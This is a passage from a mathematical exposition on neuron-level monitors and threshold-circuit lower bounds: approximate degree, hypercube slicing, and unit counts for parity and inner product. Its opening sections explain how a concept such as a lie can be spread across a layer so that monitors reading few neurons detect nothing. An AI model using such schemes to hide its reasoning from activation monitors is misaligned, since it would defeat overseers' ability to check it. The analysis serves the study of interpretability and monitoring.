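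The one-in-a-box concept, "every box contains at least one active neuron", gives a scheme that recovers the bit using only AND and OR. Take two boxes of nine neurons. In the negative cases, one box, chosen by a coin toss, is empty and the other has four active neurons. In the positive cases, with probability 3/4, both boxes have one active neuron each. Otherwise, one box, chosen by a coin toss, has all nine active and the other has one. Each box averages two active neurons in both the negative and positive cases, so each neuron is active 2/9 of the time in both. With m sufficiently large boxes, a similar scheme hides the answer from any m − 1 neurons.

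A secret can be hidden much better and still be recovered by a simple rule if each party receives a long string instead of a single bit. Bogdanov and colleagues construct schemes in which an OR of small ANDs recovers the secret with a small error rate, even though any 99% of the parties can learn nothing about it by combining their strings. A neuron with graded outputs can carry more than one bit, so the limits for on-off neurons may understate how well a real layer could hide a concept.

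### Approximate degree

A concept can also partially separate two distributions by holding more often under one than under the other. The difference between the two probabilities is its advantage. The counterpart of order for this case is approximate degree, the least degree of a polynomial that stays within a fixed error of the concept's 0/1 value on every pattern.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove that a concept has an advantage above ε on some k-wise indistinguishable pair exactly when no polynomial of degree k stays within ε/2 of it. An error of ½ is trivial because the constant polynomial ½ achieves it. If we allow any error below ½, approximate degree equals order. Bun and Thaler (2022), in *Approximate Degree in Classical and Quantum Computing*, mostly use an error equivalent to a constant below ½. Changing that constant changes the degree by at most a constant factor. The figures below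 use an error of ⅓.

OR on four neurons shows how the two sides match. Let m be the number of neurons that are on. The quadratic (1 + 5m − m²)/6 equals 1/6 at m = 0 and lies between 5/6 and 7/6 for m = 1 to 4, so it is always within 1/6 of OR. The following pair of distributions shows that no quadratic has a smaller maximum error.

| Neurons on, chosen at random | First distribution | Second distribution |
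|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/3 |

Under both distributions, each neuron is on half the time and any two neurons are on together a third of the time, so the distributions are 2-wise indistinguishable. OR is true two thirds of the time under the first distribution and always under the second, so its advantage in distinguishing them is 1/3, which is twice the error of the best quadratic approximation to OR.

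Noam Nisan and Mario Szegedy proved that, for larger n, the approximate degree of OR grows in proportion to √n. Symmetrization turns any approximating polynomial into a polynomial q(m) of no higher degree. q is at most ⅓ at m = 0 and between ⅔ and 4/3 at every whole number from 1 to n, so it must rise by at least ⅓ in the first step. Markov's inequality limits how steep a polynomial of degree d can be under these conditions, which gives d ≥ √(n/6). Chebyshev polynomials, which are as steep as the inequality allows, give an upper bound that also grows in proportion to √n. For 1,000 neurons, the two bounds put the approximate degree between 13 and 21.

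OR has order 1, so a weighted sum can detect it, but the separation, which is the gap between the detector's outputs on positive and negative inputs, can be very small. Among weighted sums of 1,000 neurons, the one closest to OR's 0/1 values gives 0.4995 when no neuron is on, 0.5005 when one is on and 1.4995 when all are on. The separation is 0.001, a thousandth of the range of the outputs, so a small amount of noise can hide the answer. A polynomial of degree 21 can achieve a separation of at least ⅓.

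| Concept on n neurons | Order | Approximate degree |
|---|---|---|
| OR, AND | 1 | Θ(√n) |
| Majority vote | 1 | Θ(n) |
| Parity | n | n |

Ramamohan Paturi proved the result for majority votes. It means that two distributions can agree on every set containing up to some fixed fraction of the neurons, while a majority vote of all the neurons still distinguishes them with a constant advantage. A high approximate degree therefore rules out low-degree scores that must stay close to 0 or 1, and probes that read too few neurons, but not a linear probe that reads the whole layer and has a sharp threshold.

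### When the views are only close

Measurements on a real network are unlikely to show exactly the same distribution for positive and negative cases on every set of k neurons. Two distributions are (k, δ)-wise indistinguishable if, for every monitor that reads k neurons, the probabilities of flagging a case from each differ by at most δ. An exact match corresponds to δ = 0.

Adding up many small tests can amplify these differences. If each test returns 0 or 1 and the sizes of the weights add up to W, the average totals can differ by as much as Wδ. For example, a detector could give a weight of 1 or −1 to each of the 41.6 billion products of at most four out of 1,000 neurons. With a δ of one in a billion, the average totals can then differ by up to 41.6.

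The weight of an approximating polynomial therefore matters as well as its degree. Huang and Viola (2020) proved that a polynomial of degree O(k) and weight 2^O(n log(1/ε)/k) can approximate OR to within ε when k is at least √(n log(1/ε)). If δ is much smaller than the reciprocal of this weight, OR's advantage in distinguishing the distributions can't be much more than the exact theorem would allow. A larger k reduces the weight, so δ doesn't have to be as small.

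Bogdanov and colleagues show that a nearly indistinguishable pair can be made exactly indistinguishable by moving each distribution a distance of at most 2δn^k. For k = 2 and 1,000 neurons, this bound is two million times δ. *Symmetric Bounded Indistinguishability* (Williamson, 2026) gives much tighter bounds for symmetric distributions, in which a pattern's probability depends only on the number of active neurons. Even then, if k is a fixed fraction of n, the required change can be exponentially larger than δ. Small differences on every set of k neurons therefore don't show that the distributions are close to an exactly indistinguishable pair.

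Williamson also bounds how much a monitor can gain by reading more than k neurons. If two symmetric distributions over 1,000 neurons agree exactly on every set of 500, the bound implies that any monitor reading 750 has an advantage below one in a billion. A monitor that reads all 1,000 may still separate them perfectly, as with parity. If the distributions agree only to within δ on every set of k neurons, a monitor reading t neurons still has a small advantage when δ is polynomially small in n, k is a fixed share of t, and t is below 0.99n but much larger than log n.

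This protection depends on symmetry. Bogdanov, Mande and colleagues (2019), in *Approximate degree, secret sharing, and concentration phenomena*, point out that without symmetry, a pair of distributions can agree on every k neurons and still be perfectly distinguishable from k + 1. Suppose a concept is stored as the parity of k + 1 particular neurons, and all the others turn on or off at random. A monitor that reads those k + 1 neurons can recover the concept, but one that reads any other set of that size learns nothing about it. The neurons in a trained network play different roles, so we have no reason to expect symmetry.

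### Which monitors these results limit

The limit is strongest for a monitor that reads at most k neurons in total, such as an alarm on one neuron. If two distributions are k-wise indistinguishable, the monitor's advantage in telling them apart is zero, even if it passes those neurons through a large nonlinear network. Choosing a new random set of k neurons for each input doesn't help, because every possible set gives the same flag rate on both distributions.

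A monitor that adds up small tests and applies a threshold can do better, because the threshold acts on information from all the tests. The theorem guarantees only that it makes some mistakes. In the lie example, suppose we give belief neurons a weight of 2 and assertion neurons a weight of 1. The total is 1,500 in the positive cases and either 1,999 or 1,001 in the negative cases, so the average is 1,500 for both. A threshold of 1,400 catches every lie and raises a false alarm on half of the negative cases.

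A bank of single-neuron alarms that flags an input if any alarm goes off computes an OR of all the neurons. It can therefore detect differences that none of its alarms can detect alone. Bogdanov and colleagues calculated that with 57 neurons, OR can distinguish some pair of distributions with an advantage of 0.3, even though the two agree on every set of nine neurons. But if the distributions agree on every set of k out of n neurons, and k is well above √n, the largest possible advantage falls exponentially in k²/n.

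Decision trees have a similar limit. A decision tree chooses which neuron to read next based on the values it has already seen, so it can read different neurons for different inputs. Even so, a tree with polynomially many leaves can have only a small advantage if k is well above √(n log n).

None of these limits applies to a multilayer classifier that reads every neuron, like the lie monitor with two hidden units. Such a classifier is limited by its number of hidden units instead, and with enough of them it can even compute parity.

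The theorem proves that a bad pair of distributions exists, but a model's inputs may look nothing like it. If three neurons are on independently, each 10% of the time, a monitor that reads just one can predict their parity correctly 82% of the time. We can't infer from order alone how often a monitor will make mistakes on natural inputs.

Nobody could check every small set of neurons in a large layer, since 1,000 neurons contain about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten. Ruling out k-wise indistinguishability for a particular dataset can be much easier, because it takes only one set of k neurons whose patterns have different frequencies in positive and negative cases. A probe that reads those neurons can do better than chance, though it may still miss many cases.

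## How many hidden units does parity need?

Parity has the highest possible order, which makes it a good test of how many hidden units a detector needs. The units in this section are threshold units, which output only 0 or 1.

A network with n hidden units and one output unit can compute the parity of n inputs. For 15 inputs, the hidden units have thresholds k from 1 to 15, and each gives every input a weight of 1. The unit with threshold k therefore outputs 1 if at least k inputs are on and 0 otherwise, so when m inputs are on, the first m hidden units are active. The output unit gives the hidden units the weights +1, −1, +1 and so on, in order of k. Its sum is 1 when m is odd and 0 when m is even, so a threshold of 0.5 gives the parity.

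Other weights might do the job with fewer units. The lower bounds come from a geometric question about cutting a cube.

### Every edge of the cube has to be cut

The 2ⁿ patterns of n on-off inputs are the corners of an n-dimensional cube. An edge joins two patterns that differ in one input, so there are n·2ⁿ⁻¹ edges. Each first-layer unit's boundary is a hyperplane, which cuts (or "slices") an edge if the unit outputs 1 at one end and 0 at the other.

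Moving along an edge of the hypercube turns one input on or off, which always changes the parity. If no first-layer hyperplane cuts a particular edge, every first-layer output is the same at both ends, and so is the network's output. The network then gives an odd pattern and an even pattern the same answer, so it doesn't compute parity. At least one first-layer hyperplane must therefore cut each edge.

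The slicing number S(n) is the least number of hyperplanes that together cut every edge of the n-dimensional hypercube. It is a lower bound on the size of the first layer, and Yehuda and Yehudayoff (2021) point out in *Slicing the Hypercube Is Not Easy* that the bound holds however many layers follow. The argument requires a strictly layered network, in which later units get information about the inputs only through the first layer.

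### A bound from counting edges

O'Neil proved in the early 1970s that S(n) grows at least as fast as √n. The proof uses an upper bound on how many edges one hyperplane can cut.

1. If a unit gives an input a negative weight, swap "on" and "off" for that input. This relabels the corners without changing the number of cut edges, so we can assume that no weight is negative.
2. Start with every input off and turn them on one at a time in a random order. The unit's total never falls, so it crosses the threshold at most once. This path along n edges therefore contains at most one cut edge.
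3. The path uses one edge between the patterns with k active inputs and those with k + 1, and each such edge is equally likely. Their number is largest in the middle of the cube, where it equals ⌈n/2⌉ times the number of ways to choose ⌈n/2⌉ inputs out of n. Call this number M. The path then uses any given edge with a probability of at least 1/M.
4. The average number of cut edges on the path is at least 1/M times the number of edges the hyperplane cuts. Since this average is at most 1, the hyperplane cuts at most M edges.

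Dividing the total number of edges by M, the most edges one hyperplane can cut, gives a lower bound of roughly √(πn/2) units in the first layer for n inputs. With 15 inputs, there are 245,760 edges and M is 51,480, so the first layer needs at least five units. With 1,000 inputs, it needs at least 40.

Counting alone can't give a much better bound. *Slicing all Edges of an n-cube Requires n^{2/3} Hyperplanes* (Klein, 2022) explains why, using the units [m ≥ k]. Most patterns have close to half of their inputs on, so a number of units proportional to √n, with thresholds near n/2, cuts almost every edge. For 1,000 inputs, 82 such units cut about 99% of the edges. Connected to an output unit with alternating weights, they also compute parity correctly on more than 99% of patterns. This design needs the other 918 units only for the rare patterns with far fewer or far more than half of their inputs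 on.

### Finding an edge that every hyperplane misses

A better bound requires searching for uncut edges in a way that favours places where the hyperplanes are sparse. Yehuda and Yehudayoff found a way to do this and raised the bound to n^0.51, the first improvement in fifty years. Klein raised it to n^(2/3), and *Improved Lower Bound for Hypercube Edge Slicing* (Sauermann and Xu, 2025) raised it to n^(13/19), or about n^0.684. The last two bounds hold up to logarithmic factors.

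All three proofs work by finding a point inside the cube that is far from most of the hyperplanes, then rounding it to a corner. If "off" is −1 and "on" is 1, and each unit's weights are scaled so that their squares add up to 1, then turning one input on or off changes a unit's total by at most 2. Sauermann and Xu describe the common strategy as follows.

1. Find a point X, with every coordinate between −½ and ½, where all but a small multiple of √n of the units have totals more than 5√(log n) away from their thresholds.
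2. Round each coordinate of X to −1 or 1 at random, keeping its average the same. A coordinate of 0.4, for example, becomes 1 with probability 0.7. With high probability, no unit's total changes by more than 3√(log n), so the distant hyperplanes are still too far away to cut any edge at the chosen corner.
3. Choose one of the n edges at that corner at random. By a theorem of Erdős, Littlewood and Offord, each of the remaining hyperplanes cuts it with a probability of at most a constant divided by √n. If there are few enough of these hyperplanes, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and some edge escapes them all.

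The proofs differ mainly in how they find X. Yehuda and Yehudayoff used a lemma from Bang's solution to Tarski's plank problem, which asks what total width of planks is needed to cover a convex body. Klein instead added up the units' weight vectors, each multiplied by a random number. With k hyperplanes, this spreads each unit's total at X over a range of about √(n/k), so the chance that X lands near a given hyperplane is about √(k/n). The expected number of nearby hyperplanes is then about k√(k/n), which is below √n when k is below n^(2/3).

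Sauermann and Xu start from a point like Klein's and add a second random combination, using only the weights of the hyperplanes that are still too close. This tends to push the point away from those hyperplanes. The hard part of the proof is showing that the push doesn't bring the point close to too many of the others.

This outline assumes that no input dominates a unit's total. Some units may have weights of many very different sizes, but their totals are rarely close to any particular value. Yehuda and Yehudayoff, like Sauermann and Xu, first deal with these units by fixing some of the inputs so that the totals of these units are all far from their thresholds. Klein instead splits each unit's weights into groups of similar size and gives each group its own random number.

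For a layer of realistic size, O'Neil's bound is still more useful. Sauermann and Xu prove that S(n) exceeds n^(13/19) divided by 10¹¹ log^(32/19) n for large enough n. Because of the factor of 10¹¹, this formula exceeds √(πn/2) only above about 10⁸¹ inputs. The newer results describe how fast S(n) grows, but they don't raise the figure of 40 for 1,000 inputs.

### Cutting the cube with fewer than n hyperplanes

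The Computational Complexity blog post *Slicing the Hypercube* (2021) notes that n hyperplanes can cut all the edges in two very different ways. One uses a separate hyperplane for each input, which cuts all the edges in that input's direction. The other uses the parallel hyperplanes of the units [m ≥ k].

Up to n = 5, the minimum number of hyperplanes needed to cut every edge of the n-dimensional cube is n. But in 1971 O'Neil reported that Michael Paterson had found five hyperplanes that cut all 192 edges of the six-dimensional cube. According to *New Bounds for Hypercube Slicing Numbers*, they cut 48, 52, 52, 60 and 60 edges. The total is 272, which means many edges are cut more than once. By O'Neil's argument, no hyperplane can cut more than 60.

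An efficient solution for a small cube also gives one for larger cubes. We can divide the inputs into groups and cut each group's edges with hyperplanes that ignore all other inputs. The two ends of an edge differ in only one input, so one of the hyperplanes for that input's group cuts the edge. Therefore, S(a + b) is at most S(a) + S(b). With groups of six, Paterson's example gives an upper bound of 5n/6, rounded up.

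That bound stood until February 2026, when Soiffer, Itty and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Upper Bounds for Slicing the Hypercube*, found eight hyperplanes that cut all 5,120 edges of the ten-dimensional cube. Groups of ten reduce the bound to 4n/5, rounded up, except that it is 4n/5 + 1 when n is an odd multiple of 5. One of the eight, with "off" written as −1, is

−2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₆) + x₇ + 3x₈ − 8x₉ − x₁₀ = 0.5.

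The last few edges were the hardest to cut. The best known sets of four hyperplanes cut 4,312 edges, and the best known sets of seven cut 5,088, all but 32. An early search program that the team wrote by hand found eight hyperplanes that cut all but six edges, but couldn't improve on that.

The team then used CPro1, a system that asks a language model for search strategies, has it write a program for each, and tests the programs automatically. Five runs produced 1,000 programs. One of the best repeatedly made small changes to the weights and gave more importance to edges that had stayed uncut for a long time. Another program, working on a larger cube, found a good partial solution in which 13 of the 15 inputs had the same weight in every hyperplane. Neither program solved the ten-dimensional case. The researchers noticed the pattern of equal weights, built it into the first program by hand,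 and found the solution after trying different settings. Paterson's example has a similar form, with three of its six inputs sharing a weight.

These results leave wide gaps. S(6) is 5, but nobody knows whether S(7) is 5 or 6. S(15) is between 5 and 13, and S(1,000) is between 40 and 800. Mathematicians conjecture that S(n) grows in proportion to n. If they are right, the lower bounds are still far too small.

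### Restricting the weights

The conjecture is true for several restricted kinds of hyperplane. The simplest case, in which no weight is negative, follows from step 2 of O'Neil's argument. A path from "all off" to "all on" has n edges, and each hyperplane cuts at most one of them, so cutting all of them takes n hyperplanes. Any first layer with fewer than n units must therefore use both positive and negative weights, as in the example above.

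| Weights in the first layer | Lower bound on the number of units | With 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Any | about √(πn/2) | 40 |
| Whole numbers from −C to C | n/(4C) | 250 if C = 1 |
| Only 1 and −1 | n/2 | 500 |
| None negative | n | 1,000 |

The bound for weights of 1 and −1 follows from a result of Alon, Bergmann, Coppersmith and Odlyzko. The bound for whole-number weights up to C comes from Sauermann and Xu's *Nondegenerate Hyperplane Covers of the Hypercube* (2025). For 1,000 inputs, it improves on the general bound only if C is at most 6.

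To prove it, Sauermann and Xu turn a problem about cutting edges into one about passing through corners. If a hyperplane cuts an edge, the totals at both ends are whole numbers less than C away from the threshold. We can therefore replace the hyperplane with 2C parallel ones, at neighbouring whole-number totals, that together pass through both ends of every edge it cuts. For each corner and each input, at least one of the new hyperplanes passes through the corner and gives that input a nonzero weight. Sauermann and Xu prove that any collection with this property has at least n/2 hyperplanes, so there were at least n/(4C) originally.

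For that last step, they take a corner p that lies on as few hyperplanes as possible. They then find at least n/2 inputs such that changing one or more of them always gives a corner that is off at least one hyperplane through p. By the choice of p, this new corner lies on at least as many hyperplanes as p does, so at least one hyperplane through the new corner must miss p. The hyperplanes that miss p therefore cover every corner except p of a smaller cube with at least n/2 dimensions. Alon and Füredi had proved that this takes at least as many hyperplanes as the smaller cube has dimensions.

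### Cutting every edge is not enough

A set of hyperplanes can cut every edge without being a usable first layer for parity. In the simplest example, there is one hyperplane per input, so the hidden units just copy the inputs. The output unit must then compute parity from the inputs themselves, which no weighted sum can do.

More layers would help in that case, but not always. For example, a network might have three inputs and four hidden units that compare x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ with the thresholds 1, 2, 3 and 4. Changing any input changes this total by 1 or 2, so at least one unit changes too, and the four hyperplanes cut every edge. But the patterns 110 and 001 both have a total of 2, so they activate the same two hidden units. No later layer can tell them apart, even though 110 is even and 001 is odd.

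S(n) is therefore only a lower bound on the number of units in the first layer. For example, the eight hyperplanes for ten inputs don't by themselves give a parity network with eight hidden units. For 1,000 inputs and one hidden layer, the results so far show that the smallest network has between 40 and 1,000 hidden units.

### Letting later units read the inputs

The slicing bound fails if later units also receive the inputs directly, through skip connections. With 15 inputs, this cuts the number of hidden units from 15 to 7. The hidden units turn on when m, the number of active inputs, reaches 2, 4 and so on up to 14. The output unit gives each input a weight of 1 and each hidden unit a weight of −2, so each active hidden unit cancels two active inputs. If 11 inputs are active, five hidden units are active and the sum is 11 − 10 = 1. The sum is 1 for odd m and 0 for even m. With two inputs,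 this is the XOR network of Rumelhart and colleagues, whose single hidden unit computes AND.

The seven hidden units don't cut the edges that go from an even number of inputs on to the next odd number, such as from zero to one. The output unit can detect those changes by itself because it receives the inputs directly.

A chain of units needs even fewer. It computes the binary digits of m, starting with the most significant, and each unit reads all 15 inputs and the outputs of the units before it.

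| Unit | Outputs 1 if | With 11 inputs on |
|---|---|---|
| a | m ≥ 8 | 11 ≥ 8, so a = 1 |
| b | m − 8a ≥ 4 | 3 < 4, so b = 0 |
| c | m − 8a − 4b ≥ 2 | 3 ≥ 2, so c = 1 |
| d | m − 8a − 4b − 2c ≥ 1 | 1 ≥ 1, so d = 1 |

The last digit, d, is the parity, so the chain has three hidden units and an output unit.

| Design | Hidden units, 15 inputs | Connections, 15 inputs | Hidden units, 1,000 inputs |
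|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 15 | 240 | 1,000 |
| One hidden layer and direct connections | 7 | 127 | 500 |
| Chain | 3 | 66 | 9 |

A form of the slicing argument still applies to the chain, but it gives a much smaller bound. We can list the units of any network so that each depends only on the inputs and earlier units. Along any edge of the cube, some unit must be the first in the list to change. The units before it stay the same along that edge, so they only shift its threshold. The first unit has one possible threshold, the second has at most two, the third at most four, and so on. A network of h units therefore gives at most 2ʰ − 1 hyperplanes, which together must cut every edge.

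For 1,000 inputs, S(n) is at least 40, so any network of threshold units needs at least six units, including the output unit. The chain uses ten. If no unit gives an input a negative weight, cutting every edge takes n hyperplanes, so the chain has the fewest units possible, with four for 15 inputs and ten for 1,000.

In a strictly layered network, the first layer needs at least S(n) units no matter how many layers follow it. The chain needs only one unit in its first layer because its later layers also receive the inputs directly. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, also have connections that skip layers, since the residual stream carries earlier activations forward to later blocks.

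### Trading units for depth

Designs with a few layers fall between one hidden layer and a long chain. For 1,000 inputs and three layers, including the output unit, we can count in blocks of 44. The first layer has 22 units, [m ≥ 44], [m ≥ 88] and so on up to [m ≥ 968]. Subtracting 44 from m for each active unit leaves a remainder r between 0 and 43. The second layer has 21 units, [r ≥ 2], [r ≥ 4] and so on up to [r ≥ 42], and the output unit subtracts 2 from r for each active second-layer unit. The total is 44 units, and using blocks of two sizes reduces it further.

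| Layers, including the output unit | Units in all, 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 501 |
| 3 | 44 |
| 4 | 22 |
| 10 | 10 |

Chen, Santhanam and Srinivasan (2018) summarise the proven bounds on this trade-off in *Average-Case Lower Bounds and Satisfiability Algorithms for Small Threshold Circuits*. Siu, Roychowdhury and Kailath showed that d layers can compute parity with O(d·n^(1/(d−1))) units, even if the weights are integers at most polynomial in n, and this is close to the best possible for weights of that size. For arbitrary weights, Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks proved a lower bound of Ω(n^(1/(2(d−1)))), so the minimum for three layers is between about n^(1/4) and √n.

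These results apply to circuits in which every layer can read the inputs. A strictly layered network can't compute parity with only about √n units in total, because its first layer alone needs at least about n^(13/19).

A network can be smaller if it is allowed some mistakes. A network with d layers can compute parity on almost all patterns with about d·n^(1/(2(d−1))) units. Chen and colleagues proved that networks with far fewer units do hardly better than guessing, even with arbitrary weights. With two layers, the transition occurs at around √n units, which fits the earlier example. For 1,000 inputs, 82 hidden units of the form [m ≥ k] are right on more than 99% of patterns, while ten are right on about 62%.

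Their proof fixes most of the inputs at random and leaves the rest free. By a theorem of Peres, each threshold unit then becomes almost constant on average, so we can replace the first layer with constants and introduce only a few errors. Repeating this removes one layer at a time until the network is a constant. If the network has few enough units, the errors remain small throughout. But the parity of the free inputs is still odd half the time, so a constant can't predict it. The argument also works for networks without strict layers, because replacing an earlier unit with a constant only shifts the thresholds of the units that take it as input.

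We can also measure a network's size by its number of connections, which theorists call wires. The design with n hidden units in one layer has about n² wires. Paturi and Saks proved that two-layer networks need Ω(n²/log² n) wires if the weights are O(log n)-bit integers, so that design is close to optimal under this restriction. For arbitrary weights, Yehuda and Yehudayoff's slicing bound raised the lower bound from n^1.5 to n^1.51, and Sauermann and Xu's bound raises it further.

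In networks of on-off units, adding layers brings the number of connections parity needs closer to n, but no fixed number of layers reduces it to a constant multiple of n. According to *Quantified Derandomization of Linear Threshold Circuits* (2017), parity with d layers takes n^(1+ε) connections, where ε shrinks exponentially as d grows, and networks of about that size exist. The excess comes from the on-off outputs, since *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) gives three-layer networks of graded units that compute parity with O(n) connections.

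## What has been proved for other concepts and deeper networks?

A network with one hidden layer can compute the parity of 20 inputs with 20 hidden units, but almost every concept on 20 inputs needs at least about 2,500. The proof of the second figure is short, but it doesn't identify any particular concept that needs that many. For concepts that mathematicians can write down, the proven lower bounds are usually far smaller.

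### Almost every concept is hard

Each of the 2ⁿ patterns of n inputs can be positive or negative, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) concepts. If small networks can compute only a tiny share of them, the rest need larger networks. A proof in *Super-Linear Gate and Super-Quadratic Wire Lower Bounds* (Kane and Williams, 2015) starts by counting the possible output units for a fixed set of s hidden units.

We can describe an output unit by s + 1 numbers: how many of the distinct hidden activity patterns that inputs can produce it accepts and, for each hidden unit, in how many accepted patterns that unit is on. Two output units with the same description must compute the same concept. If they didn't, each would accept the same number of patterns that the other rejects, and each hidden unit would be on equally often in these two groups of patterns. The first output unit's average total would then be the same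 for both groups. This is impossible, because its total reaches the threshold on every pattern that only it accepts and on none that only the second accepts.

Each of the s + 1 numbers lies between 0 and 2ⁿ, so there are at most (2ⁿ + 1)^(s+1) possible output units. Each hidden unit computes one of at most 2^(n²) linearly separable concepts. Multiplying the number of choices for each unit shows that almost every concept needs about 2ⁿ/n² hidden units or more. For 20 inputs, networks with 2,490 hidden units can compute fewer than one in 10⁷⁰⁰ concepts.

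Allowing a network to make mistakes doesn't much reduce the number of hidden units it needs. Kane and Williams show that, for most concepts, a network needs at least a constant times ε²·2ⁿ/n² hidden units to classify more than a fraction ½ + ε of the patterns correctly.

No concept on 20 inputs needs more than 524,288 hidden units, because a network can use one hidden unit to recognise each positive pattern, or each negative pattern if those are fewer.

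The same counting argument applies to networks with any number of layers. If we list the units in order, the k-th can take input from the n inputs and the k − 1 earlier units, which gives at most (2ⁿ + 1)^(n+k) possibilities. For 20 inputs, almost every concept needs at least 304 units in total, however we arrange them. Extra layers might reduce the requirement from thousands of units to hundreds, but it still grows roughly like the square root of 2ⁿ/n for larger n.

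### Inner product mod 2

The standard test case for a named concept is inner product mod 2, the parity of n ANDs. Its inputs are n pairs of neurons, and it holds when both neurons are on in an odd number of pairs.

We can write the concept as a grid with 2ⁿ rows, one for each pattern of the first neurons in the pairs, and 2ⁿ columns, one for each pattern of the second neurons. An entry is 1 if the concept holds and −1 if it doesn't. Any two rows agree in exactly half of the columns, so they are perpendicular vectors.

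This limits how uneven any part of the grid can be. Any a rows and b columns meet in a block of ab entries. The sum of the a rows is a vector of length √(a·2ⁿ), and any b of its entries add up to at most √b times that length. The entries of the block therefore add up to at most √(ab·2ⁿ) in absolute value, which is Lindsey's lemma. If all the entries in a block are equal, ab can be at most 2ⁿ.

It follows that inner product needs at least n/2 units, whatever their weights and however many layers they form.

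1. List the units so that each reads only inputs and earlier units. The first unit adds a total from the row to a total from the column and compares the sum with its threshold.
2. Find the median row total and the median column total. If the two medians together reach the threshold, the unit is on wherever both totals are at or above their medians. If not, it is off wherever both are at or below them. Either way, its output is constant on a block with at least half of the rows and half of the columns.
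3. Inside that block, the first unit only shifts the second unit's threshold, so we can repeat the step. After s units, at least 2^(n−s) rows and 2^(n−s) columns remain, and every unit is constant there.
4. The network's output is then constant too, so 2^(n−s) × 2^(n−s) is at most 2ⁿ, and s is at least n/2.

For 1,000 pairs, computing the inner product takes at least 500 units. A network of 1,010 units is enough: 1,000 AND units followed by the ten-unit chain that computes the parity of 1,000 inputs. Kane and Williams credit linear bounds for inner product at any depth to Groeger and Turán and to Roychowdhury, Orlitsky and Siu.

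### Exponential bounds for small weights

Much stronger bounds hold for one hidden layer if its weights can't be too large. András Hajnal, Wolfgang Maass and colleagues proved the first such bound in 1993, using what is now called the discriminator lemma. If the output unit has whole-number weights whose absolute values add up to W, then for any distribution of positive cases and any distribution of negative cases, some hidden unit distinguishes the two with an advantage of at least 1/W.

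The output unit's total is a whole number that is higher on every positive case than on any negative case, so its average over the positive cases is at least 1 higher than its average over the negative cases. If the weights add up to W, at least one of the advantages must therefore be 1/W or more.

A hidden unit with small weights has little advantage on inner product. If the weights are whole numbers from −w to w, the row total can take at most 2nw + 1 values. The unit is on in the same columns for all rows with the same total, so it is on in at most 2nw + 1 blocks of the grid. By Lindsey's lemma, the difference between the numbers of positive and negative entries in each block is small compared with the size of the whole grid. The unit's advantage is therefore at most about 2(2nw + 1)/2^(n/2).

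With 100 pairs and no weight larger than 1 in absolute value, the advantage is at most 3.6 × 10⁻¹³, so the network needs at least 2.8 trillion hidden units. With a second hidden layer, it needs at most 200, of which 100 are AND units and 100 compute the parity of their outputs.

Noam Nisan later proved an exponential lower bound that requires limits only on the output weights. Jürgen Forster's work on sign-rank led to one that requires limits only on the hidden weights.

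The rank of a grid of numbers is the largest number of rows you can choose so that none is a weighted sum of the others. Bun and Juvekar define a grid's sign-rank as the smallest rank of any real-valued grid with the same signs. It equals the number of features the two parties need in their proof about ANDs.

If a hidden unit is on in K separate blocks, the grid of its values has rank at most K. With s such units, the grid for the output unit's total minus its threshold has rank at most sK + 1, whatever the output weights are. Every entry of this grid has the right sign, so sK + 1 is at least the concept's sign-rank.

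For inner product, Forster proved that the sign-rank is at least 2^(n/2). If r features are enough, he showed, we can rewrite them so that each row and column becomes a vector of length 1 with r coordinates, and the row vectors are spread evenly in all directions. For any column, the squares of its products with the 2ⁿ row vectors then add up to 2ⁿ/r. No product is larger than 1 in size, so the sizes of the products add up to at least 2ⁿ/r for each column and 4ⁿ/r over the whole grid. But each product has the same sign as its grid entry, and the grid's rows are at right angles to each other, which limits the sum of the sizes to 2^(3n/2). Therefore r is at least 2^(n/2).

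For 100 pairs and hidden weights of −1, 0 or 1, the network needs at least 5.6 trillion hidden units, even if the output unit's weights are unlimited.

| Hidden weights | Output weights | Hidden units needed for inner product |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 2^Ω(n) |
| Any | Small | 2^Ω(n) |
| Small | Any | 2^Ω(n) |
| Any | Any | Ω(n) is the best bound known |

Neither argument works for the last row. Hidden weights of 1, 2, 4 and so on can give every row a different total, so a single unit may need an exponential number of blocks. Large output weights can amplify exponentially small advantages.

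Concepts built from ordinary logic can also have high sign-rank. Alexander Razborov and Alexander Sherstov found a concept with a few layers of AND and OR whose sign-rank is exponential. Frick, Hosseini and Vasileuski (2026) later developed a topological method in *A ℤ₂–Topological Framework for Sign-rank Lower Bounds* and used it to find, up to lower-order terms, the sign-rank of Gap Hamming Distance, the problem of telling pairs of patterns that differ in many places from pairs that differ in few.

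### One hidden layer with any weights

With 1,000 inputs, almost every concept needs about 10²⁹⁵ units in a single hidden layer. The argument above proves only that inner product on 500 pairs needs at least 250 units in total. Before the work of Kane and Williams, nobody had proved that any explicit function needs more than a linear number of hidden units.

This has been proved for Andreev's function. Half of its n inputs form a table of 2^k entries, and the other half form k equal groups. The parities of the groups, read as a binary number, give the position of the table entry that the function returns. With 32 inputs, for example, there are 16 table entries and four groups of four.

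The proof turns the counting argument into a bound for a specific function. Filling in the table at random and fixing all but one neuron in each group at random leaves a random concept on k neurons, where k is about log n. By the counting argument, this concept needs about n/log² n hidden units.

But fixing so many inputs makes most threshold units constant. If a majority vote of a million inputs has only 20 left free, those 20 can change the result only when the fixed inputs are almost tied, which happens about 1.6% of the time. Kane and Williams show that any threshold unit stays non-constant with probability at most O(log n/√n). Since n/log² n units must stay non-constant, the original network needs about n^1.5/log³ n units.

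They also proved a lower bound of about n^2.5 on the number of connections. Both bounds hold even for a network that is right only slightly more than half the time. A network with two hidden layers can compute Andreev's function exactly with O(n) units, so adding a second layer reduces the number of units needed. Their best network with one hidden layer has O(n³/log n) units.

These formulas give little information about layers of realistic size. Even if we take the unstated constant to be 1 and use base-2 logarithms, n^1.5/log³ n exceeds n only above about 600 million inputs.

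Later work raised the exponents, but for functions that are much harder to compute. In 2016, Suguru Tamaki, and separately Josh Alman, Timothy Chan and Ryan Williams, proved bounds close to n² for a function in the class E^NP. A computer can evaluate any function in this class in 2^O(n) steps if it gets instant answers to NP problems, such as whether some input satisfies a given logical formula. In March 2026, *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang) raised the bound to almost n^2.5.

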